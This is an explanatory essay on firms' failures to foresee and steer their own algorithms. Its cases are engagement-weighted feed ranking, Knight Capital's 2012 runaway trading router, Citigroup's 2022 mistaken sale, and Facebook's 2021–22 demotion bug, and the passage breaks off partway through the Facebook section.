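# When Companies Failed to Foresee or Steer Their Own Algorithms

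## What it means to steer an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn an input into an output. Companies now use algorithms to trade shares, place advertisements and choose which posts and videos people see, without anyone approving each action. A company sets up such a system for a purpose, but the system's effects may not match that purpose, as several large companies have learned late and in public.

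Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when its staff failed to stop its software in time. Facebook rebuilt its feed in 2018 to bring friends and families closer together, but the change gave outrage more reach. Its engineers spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for the cause of a ranking fault. Researchers at Twitter measured a political skew in the company's feed but could not explain it. Facebook's software generated advertising categories and pages that no employee had reviewed. On YouTube, makers of disturbing children's videos adapted to what the site recommended. Other companies have switched off a faulty feature instead of repairing it. Developers of language models, which are trained on text to generate text, now face similar questions. People who study these episodes disagree on whether they were mistakes that engineers can fix, decisions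 that owners don't want to admit, or signs that owners are losing control of their systems.

### How a feed gets its order

Most of these cases involve a recommender system: software that selects and orders posts, videos or ads for each user. The network X, formerly Twitter, describes its own system in public, and the description that X (2026) released gives the steps. When a user opens the app, the software gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has responded to before. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked accounts. A model then estimates, for every remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it, block its author and so on, through fifteen kinds of action. The system multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, which is the number of points the formula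 gives to that kind of action, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Blocks and reports carry negative weights. After some adjustments, such as keeping one author from filling the screen, the software sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. This scoring and sorting is called ranking.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2023 the published weights gave a reply 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135, or 0.205. For a quarrelsome post about parking, the chances are 4%, 1% and 3%, and the score is 0.435. The parking post ranks higher, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it and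 nobody at the company wrote a rule favouring quarrels.

Engagement means the user actions that a platform records, such as likes, comments, reshares and viewing time. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan explains why nearly every platform ranks posts by it. Companies want revenue, returning users and perhaps some civic good, but a computer can't use those goals directly to choose which post to show someone now. It can use engagement, because each post on the screen immediately gets a reaction or doesn't. Engagement is a proxy, a countable quantity that a company has its system raise in place of what the company wants, and the two can differ widely. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected viewing time.

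### Hand-written rules and learned models

In 2010, Facebook ranked its feed with a formula called EdgeRank. It combined the user's closeness to the poster, a weight for the type of item (a photo counted for more than plain text) and the item's age. Engineers set all of these values by judgement, and anyone who had the formula could work out why a photo ranked above a status update.

Engineers build a learned model by giving a program a record of past behaviour, showing who saw which post and what they did next. The program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its estimates match the record. If photos hold one user's attention and event notices hold another's, the estimates will reflect that, though nobody decided that they should. X claims to have removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from its "For You" feed.

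Using a learned model to select posts improves prediction but makes the code harder to interpret. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann observed that earlier versions of X's code openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas in the 2026 version a learned model controls the selection. If such a model favors certain posts, that preference is spread across millions of learned numbers, and a reader can't find it in any one line of code.

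People still decide a good deal, however. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts of what users will do, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each action is worth. A company that blames "the algorithm" for a feed full of quarrels is describing the forecasts but omitting its own choice of weights.

### How a company tests a change

Before launching a change to everyone, a company usually tries it on a random sample of users and compares them with a control group of randomly chosen users who don't get the change. Since chance alone sorted people into the two groups, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a reverse-chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues used that group as their baseline in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*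 (2021).

These tests can miss some of an algorithm's effects. Users influence one another, and people in Twitter's control group still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had reshared, so Huszár and colleagues expected their comparison to understate the true effect. Most tests are also short. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, which a two-week trial would have missed. Narayanan adds that even long tests can miss some harms. If a feed damages an election, the control group is affected too, so the two groups will look the same.

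### The five abilities

Steering capacity is an owner's ability to make an algorithm have the effects the owner intends. It consists of the abilities to foresee, detect, explain, correct and stop those effects. An invented recipe-sharing app can illustrate them.

Foreseeing means knowing before launch what a change will do. For example, the managers of a recipe app might plan to rank recipes by how often users save them, and an analyst might correctly warn that desserts will crowd out dinners.

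Detecting an effect means noticing it once it has begun. The managers launch anyway, and six weeks later a staff dietitian sees that users who registered as diabetic are getting twice as much sugar in their feeds. She can see this only because someone had the system record sugar. Everyone else watches the number of saves, which has gone up.

Explaining an algorithm's behavior means tracing an effect to its cause. For example, engineers might discover that people save pictures of cakes they never bake, and that the formula gives those saves as many points as saves from people who cook the dish regularly.

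Correcting an algorithm means removing an unwanted effect while the system keeps doing its job. For example, suppose a company's recipe recommendations have become more sugary. The company changes the scoring so that a save earns full points only when the user returns to the recipe. Sugar falls back to its old level, and people still find things to cook.

Stopping an algorithm means ending its effect at once, however much that disrupts the service. For example, if a recipe for home-canned beans with a dangerously short cooking time starts to spread, the engineer on duty might turn off all recommendations within minutes.

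An owner can have one of these abilities and lack another. Returning a system to an earlier version may end a harm whose cause nobody ever learns. Engineers may fully understand an effect and still be unable to correct it, if every change that removes the harm also makes the system useless for its purpose. An owner has months to act on a feed that slowly gets nastier but may have only minutes to act on a trading program, so the same reaction speed can be enough for the first and too slow for the second.

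### Unwanted effects and accepted ones

The definition refers to the owner's intentions, which may be bad. Suppose the recipe app's owner learns that the feed is making diabetic users sicker, but leaves it alone because the fix would reduce saves and therefore advertising income. The owner still has all five abilities and is getting the result they want, so this is not a loss of steering, even though it harms the public. Law, competition or public pressure would do more to end such harm than better engineering.

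Everyday language blurs the difference between effects a company did not foresee and effects it foresaw and accepted. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, a term that covers only those nobody foresaw. The later phrase "unintended consequences" also covers effects that an algorithm's owner expected and did not want for their own sake, but accepted. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on how people talk about technology design, argues that the phrase serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns.

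The extra sugar was an unintended effect for six weeks. It became an accepted effect on the day the owner knew about it, had a working fix and chose not to use it. A company that decides never to record sugar falls in between. It has not exactly accepted the harm, but it has chosen to be unable to detect it.

### Two firms with the same feed

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, show their users the same harmful feed. Alder has a setting that would reduce the harm but leaves it alone because changing it would lower engagement. Birch changes a setting meant to reduce the harm, but it has no effect. Alder can steer its algorithm and Birch, at least in this respect, can't, but nobody could tell this from the feeds alone.

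Much outside research on platforms looks only at feeds. Investigators set up dummy accounts, collect pages and compare what different users see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that these methods can show how a system behaves but not why.

Published source code shows only part of how a company steers its algorithm. Bekavac and Mayer worked through X's 2025 release, some 615,000 lines, tracing each decision in the finished feed back to whatever produced it. They found 13 places where running code depends on a model, list or setting missing from the release. All 30 ranking weights were zero because X sets the real values elsewhere while the system runs. The release also contained inactive leftovers from 2023 that a reader could easily mistake for active rules. Outsiders cannot confirm that X uses the published code. X closed one of these gaps in August 2026 by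 publishing ranking weights, but the current weights do not show who changed them, why, or what happened next.

Alder and Birch differ in their history, so to tell them apart an outsider would need a dated record of the settings in the live system, the results of the company's own tests against a control group (including tests of changes it never launched), and the messages in which managers decided what to do about those results. Alder's files would show a trial in which the lever worked, followed by a decision not to use it. Birch's would show a launch that had no measurable effect. Some of this evidence is legally accessible in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act, which puts its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender system works and gives vetted researchers access to non-public data on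 systemic risks. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the act neither lists source code among those data nor excludes it.

The firms can be hard to tell apart even with their files open. Alder's lever counts as working only if someone has tried it. If Alder never ran a trial, its managers do not know whether they could reduce the harm, and a critic who accuses them of choosing the harm is guessing.

Birch may have adjusted the wrong thing. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking formula, calibrated it on posts from the 2024 American election campaign, and looked for ways to reduce the reach of posts that link to unreliable sources, relative to posts that link to reliable ones. They tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them made matters worse. The weights X adopted in 2026, which cut a reply from 13.5 points to 5, left the balance statistically unchanged. (In the parking example above, with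 the other weights held fixed, the quarrel also stays on top at 5 points, and the reply weight would have to fall below 2 before the holiday photo overtook it.) A new form of formula did help. It marks a post down unless its predicted replies and quotations are high enough, however many likes are predicted. At the settings Li and Gao recommend, this rule cut the share of exposure going to unreliable sources by 5 to 8%. The effect is modest, and the simulated ranker has only 18 inputs, where X's takes several thousand, and includes no publishers who learn to game the new rule. Still, it shows how a company could adjust one weight for a year, see no change and wrongly conclude that it couldn't control its feed. If Birch is in that position, it has lost the ability to explain its feed, and regaining that ability might also let it correct the feed.

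### Three readings of a failure

The error reading holds that an episode was an ordinary engineering mistake that routine engineering can fix. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), a Wall Street Journal report, Hagey and Horwitz quote Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, expressing a similar view, that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company has a team to find and limit the damage. This reading is more plausible if the failure has a specific cause, a repair removes the effect, and the same kind of failure does not return. It is less plausible if similar "isolated" mistakes keep happening.

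If the effect was a choice, the owner could have changed it but was unwilling to accept the losses. The best evidence is documents showing that a fix worked in a trial, that the company estimated what it would lose by adopting it, and that it refused. Outsiders rarely see such documents without a leak or a court order. Profit alone is weaker evidence than it looks, since an owner can profit from an effect it had no means of changing. Narayanan accepts that profit is part of the reason platforms have done so little about the harms of engagement ranking, but not the whole reason.

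The capacity-loss reading takes an episode as a sign that owners are becoming less able to steer their systems. Failed corrections would support it, as would engineers with full access who cannot find a cause. But showing a decline requires comparing two dates, since a company that could not explain its feed in 2021 may never have been able to. Narayanan gives some evidence of a decline at Facebook, where the learned system that replaced EdgeRank left engineers fewer settings to adjust. He thinks engineers now have "very little" control over the effects of recommendation algorithms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a broader argument, that human influence over society's main systems could erode through many small shifts, with no single leap in what AI can do. It describes where such a trend would lead, but whether owners of algorithms are part of that trend depends on what happened in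 particular companies.

One episode may fit more than one reading. A company can make an honest error, find it, and then keep it because it is profitable. In Narayanan's account of Facebook, the engineers have little control partly because they chose to build a system that was neutral between kinds of content and trusted the data to settle the rest. Hagey and Horwitz's sources on Facebook's 2018 change said both that the chief executive turned down a remedy and that the platform had outgrown the company's understanding of it. Both accounts can be true, because a company can fail to foresee an effect and later choose not to correct it.

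## Stopping a system that runs away: Knight Capital, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a Jersey City broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares, began buying and selling on its own. Knight did not have the time that Facebook's engineers had in 2021–22, when they could look for the ranking fault while the feed kept running. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

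### The old code and the missed server

Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders according to how many shares were on offer. If a customer wants 500 shares, such a program might send five child orders of 100. It must then stop, so it has to count the shares it has already bought.

Until 2003, Knight used a SMARS function called Power Peg, which had a counter of this kind. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it for something else. They didn't test Power Peg again, and without the counter it could no longer detect when an order was complete. This was a latent defect, a fault that has no visible effect until something triggers it.

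Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange planned to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched the function on. Setting the flag to "yes" would run the new code on servers that had it, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

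From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

Knight had one more chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. At about 8:01, some pre-market orders reached SMARS, and an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

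### Forty-five minutes of trading

Seven servers processed the new programme's orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

The 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it was "short" by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

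Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes it spent building them up. This average is only a rough guide to the pace of the losses, because Knight realised them only "ultimately", in the SEC's word.

Knight's own trades also moved prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight made up more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it made up more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that buys so much drives up the price it pays, and its buying no longer supports the price when it sells. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

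### Why staff could not stop it

Senior staff noticed a problem as soon as the market opened. They saw a large volume of positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. But the account collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from.

Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had taken place and sent no automatic alerts. It didn't display each account's limits, so staff had to know a limit already to see that Knight had passed it. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports on 1 August were inaccurate.

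Even a perfect display would not have stopped the router, because Knight had not connected PMON to order entry. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it had no automatic effect. Another control limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that Knight had received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

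Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS by hand, but that would also have interrupted legitimate business, since SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in American-listed shares. Knight had no procedures for deciding when that was justified. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still trading.

The technicians made things worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This kind of return to an earlier version, called a rollback, is an understandable thing to try when a system goes wrong just after an update. But in the earlier version the flag still meant Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the seven servers began to do what the eighth had been doing. The staff had tried to correct the system before they could explain the fault, which they would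 not have needed to do to disconnect it.

### What a firm-wide limit would have done

American rules already required better controls than Knight had. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges. These brokers must have controls that block an order if it looks erroneous, duplicates another, or would take the firm past a total it has set in advance. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Brokers had to comply with part of the rule from 14 July 2011, more than a year before Knight's accident, and with the rest from that November.

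Knight had no firm-wide limit connected to its orders. Counting purchases and short sales together, it built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. At that pace, the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. A limit of $100 million for all such unmatched trades would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. If the loss had stayed at about 7% of the positions, it would have been around $7 million. Even a $1 billion limit would have stopped the router after about seven minutes, for a loss of about $69 million. The pace surely varied over the morning, so these figures show only the rough scale of the difference a limit could have made.

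The limit would have to apply to the total of Knight's purchases and short sales. The difference between them was only about $350 million, so a $1 billion limit on that difference, which firms often watch because gains on one side can offset losses on the other, might never have triggered. A $100 million limit on it would have taken about 13 minutes to trigger.

The SEC also pointed to a simpler control, which compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If a customer has asked for 500 shares, the control blocks the trade that would bring the total to 600. It repeats, outside the router, the count that Power Peg had lost, and it would have worked whatever caused the excess. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they lost too much money.

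### An ordinary mistake, up to a point

Much of this supports reading the accident as an error. Investigators could trace its causes to particular pieces of code and a particular server. The preventive steps that the SEC listed would have taken little effort: a second person to check the installation, a procedure for reading the e-mails, and a retest in 2005. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would also have been easy.

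Such a list is easier to draw up in hindsight, because in July 2012 nobody knew which of the many possible checks would matter. But Knight had already had a warning from an earlier loss. One weekend in October 2011 it ran a disaster-recovery exercise with test data, and on the Monday a trading desk was still using those data to generate real price quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item about test data to a checklist. Nobody asked whether Knight could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems, whatever their cause. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted "narrowly", with changes meant to stop the exact same problem from happening again.

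Knight's review under the new rule had a similar weakness. Staff listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is less than the rule requires. The SEC accepted that the wording was accidental and that he believed the controls complied. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement of its first case under the rule, Daniel Hawke, the head of its market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

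There is less evidence that the failure was a choice. Knight gained nothing from the runaway trades, and its chief executive's mistaken belief that the firm complied is hard to reconcile with a deliberate decision to go without a limit. Knight did choose to leave old code on live servers, but nothing suggests that it weighed the danger and accepted it. Knight also lost some capacity, because its engineers knew less about their router in 2012 than in 2003, when Power Peg still worked and people still used it. Deleting old code and testing the rest can reverse that kind of decline.

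A more general objection to explaining the failure as an error comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in some technologies because their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, since they also add complexity and can make operators overconfident. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) draw on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm to argue that automated markets fit Perrow's description.

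Knight's accident partly fits Perrow's argument. A counter moved in 2005, a flag reused in 2012 and one missed server were each harmless alone, and the rollback spread the fault in a way the technicians did not expect. But Min and Borch also draw on research into organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. People there report small failures, resist simple explanations of them and learn from them before they grow. Knight did the opposite after October 2011. A firm also doesn't need to foresee every interaction between its programs if it can block their final output. Perrow's argument is therefore a good reason to expect more latent defects, but a weaker reason to expect each one to cost $460 million.

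### Citigroup's mistaken sale, 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London arm made a much larger mistake, which shows how well this kind of control works in practice. The American rule did not govern the London business, but British rules also required firms to have systems that prevent erroneous orders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in British financial markets, gives its findings in its *Final Notice* (2024).

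On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

One field on the screen then showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. It should have shown the basket's value, but the price feed behind it was unavailable, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus 1. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

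A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, but most reported "soft blocks", which a trader can. The trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block was meant to flag any basket worth more than $100 million, but it could not give a total because of the missing prices. A final confirmation box did show a value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

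What happened to the basket, by the FCA's count, was as follows:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks at order entry cancelled some orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept others | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended others during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6bn |

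Automatic controls and rejections therefore removed about 94% of the basket by value, while the warnings that a person could dismiss removed nothing. The trading algorithm also limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, roughly 24 times the intended amount but only 0.3% of the erroneous order. An index of continental European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

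The people monitoring the trading did no better than Knight's staff. The team responsible for such orders was on scheduled leave, and the team covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members called other desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A third team e-mailed the covering team about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later after getting no reply. The trader had found the mistake while looking at a risk screen for another reason, which showed a large short position instead of a long one.

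A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the accident, but the bank had never extended it to London. Another control, which suspended trading in a share once the price had moved by a certain percentage, had become too loose. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in the volatile markets of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. Within eleven days of the accident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion block in London, put the price control back to 5% and cut the cap on a single order in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. The speed of these repairs supports the view that the weak controls were an error, as does the bank's existing use of the main control in New York.

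But regulators had been complaining about Citigroup's trading controls for years. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, describes repeated warnings from 2018 onwards. In May 2018, a Citigroup trading desk sent an exchange a large buy order without the matching sell order and lost $2.7 million. From January 2020 to February 2021, traders changed a maximum-value limit in one of the bank's systems 985 times without the approval that bank policy required. Citigroup tested each system separately but never tested how an order travelled through several of them. It repaired most of the faults that its internal reviews identified between 2018 and 2022, but it still lacked the most important block.

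The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, noted that this was the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

Citigroup lost about a tenth of what Knight lost, on an order far larger than anything Knight's router traded. This is some evidence that automatic limits work, but it doesn't show how much the rules achieved, because a typing error differs from a faulty program and the two accidents happened in different markets. The new $4 billion block is also almost 70 times the size of the trade the London trader wanted to make, so it guards against absurdly large orders but would let through many that are still far too large, which the lower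 cap on single orders has to catch.

### When many firms stop at once

A limit that protects one firm can cause trouble for others. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share values fell by about $1 trillion in less than half an hour, and Min and Borch note that the crisis worsened as many traders quickly left the market. When traders leave, fewer people remain to buy what others are trying to sell. Min and Borch therefore warn that safety practices that make sense for each firm can, under some conditions, make the whole market less stable. They still want firms to adopt those practices, but they also want regulators to deal with the connections between firms.

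*AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* makes a related criticism of regulators, that their rules on order limits, testing and emergency halts often assume one firm's fault directly disturbs the market. That assumption is reasonable for Knight and Citigroup, because in each case one firm's orders were at fault and that firm could have blocked them, but it fits the Flash Crash less well.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* plays down the danger, arguing that markets have recovered within minutes from every flash crash so far because traders recognise a malfunction and don't mistake it for bad economic news. The fall in European shares in May 2022 was also brief. But a firm in Knight's position still has to pay for the trades it made before the market recovered.

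### Errors in 2025 and 2026

The market access rule has not made brokers' limits reliable. In December 2025, fifteen years after the SEC adopted the rule, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, reported in its annual review that its examiners were still finding firms with unreasonable capital and credit limits for orders, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

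On 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb wanted to pay small cash prizes to customers. An employee entered "BTC", for bitcoin, instead of "won", and Bithumb credited 249 people with a total of 620,000 bitcoins. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* put their value at about 56 trillion won and reported that no second person had to approve the payment. Some customers began to sell, and the price of bitcoin on the exchange plunged.

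Bithumb could credit bitcoins that it didn't have because customers' balances are entries in its own ledger. Financial News (2026) reported that the amount was more than 12 times what the exchange held. Checking the total payout against Bithumb's holdings would have blocked it, much as comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have stopped Knight's router. Two days later, South Korea's Financial Services Commission announced in *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026) that regulators would inspect every such exchange for checks of this kind, and that a planned law would make exchanges liable for losses from errors in their data systems. Bithumb reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won, or $1.6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026).

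Rules can also delay a halt, as a smaller accident showed nine days after Bithumb's. After an update at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency platform that lends against deposits, a faulty component priced one digital asset at about $1 instead of more than $2,000. The system treated customers' deposits as nearly worthless, and other people's trading programs seized them cheaply. AzerNEWS's *Crypto exchange suffers loss due to AI* (2026) put the damage at about $1.8 million. According to the same report, Moonwell's team spotted the problem soon after it began but needed special approvals for an urgent change and could not stop all of the losses in time. Unlike Knight's staff, Moonwell's team had a procedure for emergencies, but it was too slow. AzerNEWS blamed artificial intelligence, but the fault it described was a wrongly configured price.

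Trading firms have begun to use systems that are harder to understand than Knight's. Christian Borch's book *Trading Beyond Understanding*, which the University of Copenhagen introduced in a 2026 piece of the same name, describes firms whose learned models generate trading strategies in ways that even the models' designers can find opaque. A limit on orders would work on such a model just as it would have worked on Power Peg, because it is based on the number of shares and the amount of money, whatever the program's reason for sending the order. Finding the cause afterwards would be much harder than it was at Knight, since a learned model, like the one behind X's feed, may have no single line of code at fault.

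## Finding the cause: Facebook's ranking bug of 2021–22

In October 2021, engineers at Facebook noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed's software was supposed to hold such posts back, and the engineers could not find out why it was failing. The surge faded and returned until 11 March 2022, when they fixed what Meta, Facebook's parent company, later called a software bug. Engineers use "bug" more narrowly than most people, who apply it to almost any computer error, and the difference affects what the software's owner can hope to repair.

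### What counts as a bug

A specification sets out what a program must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that blocks call centres by checking each incoming call against a list of their numbers, which it updates every few days. If a call from a listed number gets through, the program has departed from its specification, which is a bug, and programmers must change the program. If a call centre rings from a new number that isn't on the list yet, the user is just as annoyed, but the app has done what its specification requires. Programmers could search the code and find nothing wrong, because they need to change the specification.

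Both calls would count as failures of the service under the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The paper calls a latent defect like Knight's a dormant fault.

Engineers can in principle fix a bug, because the specification already describes the right behaviour and their task is to find where the program departs from it. This assumes that the specified system can be built. Sometimes physical laws or costs rule it out, and the designers have to revise the specification.

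Departures from intended behavior are harder to identify in learned models. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out that a wrong answer does not necessarily indicate a bug, since no such model is guaranteed to be completely accurate. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) lists the lack of a requirements specification among the typical weaknesses of these models. If a model that looks for nudity flags one photo of a sand dune, that may be an ordinary error. If it flags every dune because someone mislabelled the training photos, it has a bug in its data, which *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) counts as a possible location for bugs alongside the program itself. Some unwanted effects may not come from a bug at all, possibly including the political skew that Twitter measured.

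Facebook's case was easier to classify because the company had a rule. On 23 September 2021, a few weeks before the surge, *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (Stepanov, 2021) announced a public list of the kinds of content that the News Feed would demote, meaning show to fewer people without deleting. The list included posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false. Facebook paid about 80 organisations for such ratings, according to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022). The feed would spread a false post that the fact-checkers had overlooked even without a bug, but failing to demote one they had flagged broke Facebook's rule.

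### Five surges

The main public source is The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), which drew on an internal report shared within Facebook the week before. The defect dated from 2019 but had no noticeable impact until October 2021, when views of posts from accounts Facebook had marked as repeat misinformation offenders rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The feed also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Engineers called the episode a "massive ranking failure" and graded it a level-one "site event", one level below emergencies such as a global outage.

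A failure to demote harmful posts could have raised their views by 30% without any boost, although several headlines described Facebook as "boosting" them. If demotion normally cuts a post's views by 23%, switching it off raises them by 30%, because 1 ÷ 0.77 is about 1.3. If demotion normally halves a post's views, switching it off doubles them, so a 30% rise would mean that it had failed for only about three posts in ten. Facebook had not disclosed how strongly it demoted posts, so outsiders could not choose between these explanations. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) had criticised this gap on 19 October 2021, the same month the engineers noticed the surge.

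The Verge also reported that the fault exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Gizmodo's *Oopsies* changed this to half of all *users*, and applied the 30% figure to nudity, violence and state media as well.

### Meta's reply

Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, confirmed the incident and said the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He said the bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". In a statement published in Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), Meta accused The Verge of vastly overstating the problem. It argued that the bug affected only "a very small number of views" because the overwhelming majority of posts are not eligible for demotion.

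This reply and The Verge's account can both be true. If the fault could affect half of every 10,000 feed views, and 1% of those 5,000 were views of posts that Facebook wanted to demote, a 30% rise in those 50 views would add 15 views, or 0.15% of the total. A company watching an average across the whole feed would barely notice the increase. It would still amount to 1.5 million extra views per billion, all of posts that Facebook had decided to demote. The 1% is invented for illustration, and Meta published no actual figure.

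*Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) listed what readers still did not know, including how many posts the fault had affected and which kinds gained most. Outsiders had few ways to find out. Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, to new users and broken up the team that ran it. Meta's regular reports on rule-breaking content give totals without causes, so they could not have shown whether any rise in violent content in early 2022 came from the bug or the war in Ukraine.

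Outsiders also had to take the diagnosis on trust, because Meta said that it had "traced the root cause to a software bug" but did not describe the bug. A proper explanation would identify the part of the system that skipped the demotions, and show why a defect from 2019 did no noticeable harm for two years and why the surges then kept fading and coming back.

### Three intervals

The time that a fault lasts divides into three intervals, which test different abilities. The detection interval runs from the start of the problem until the owner notices it. The diagnosis interval runs from there until the owner knows the cause, and the repair interval from there until the fix. For Facebook they come out as follows:

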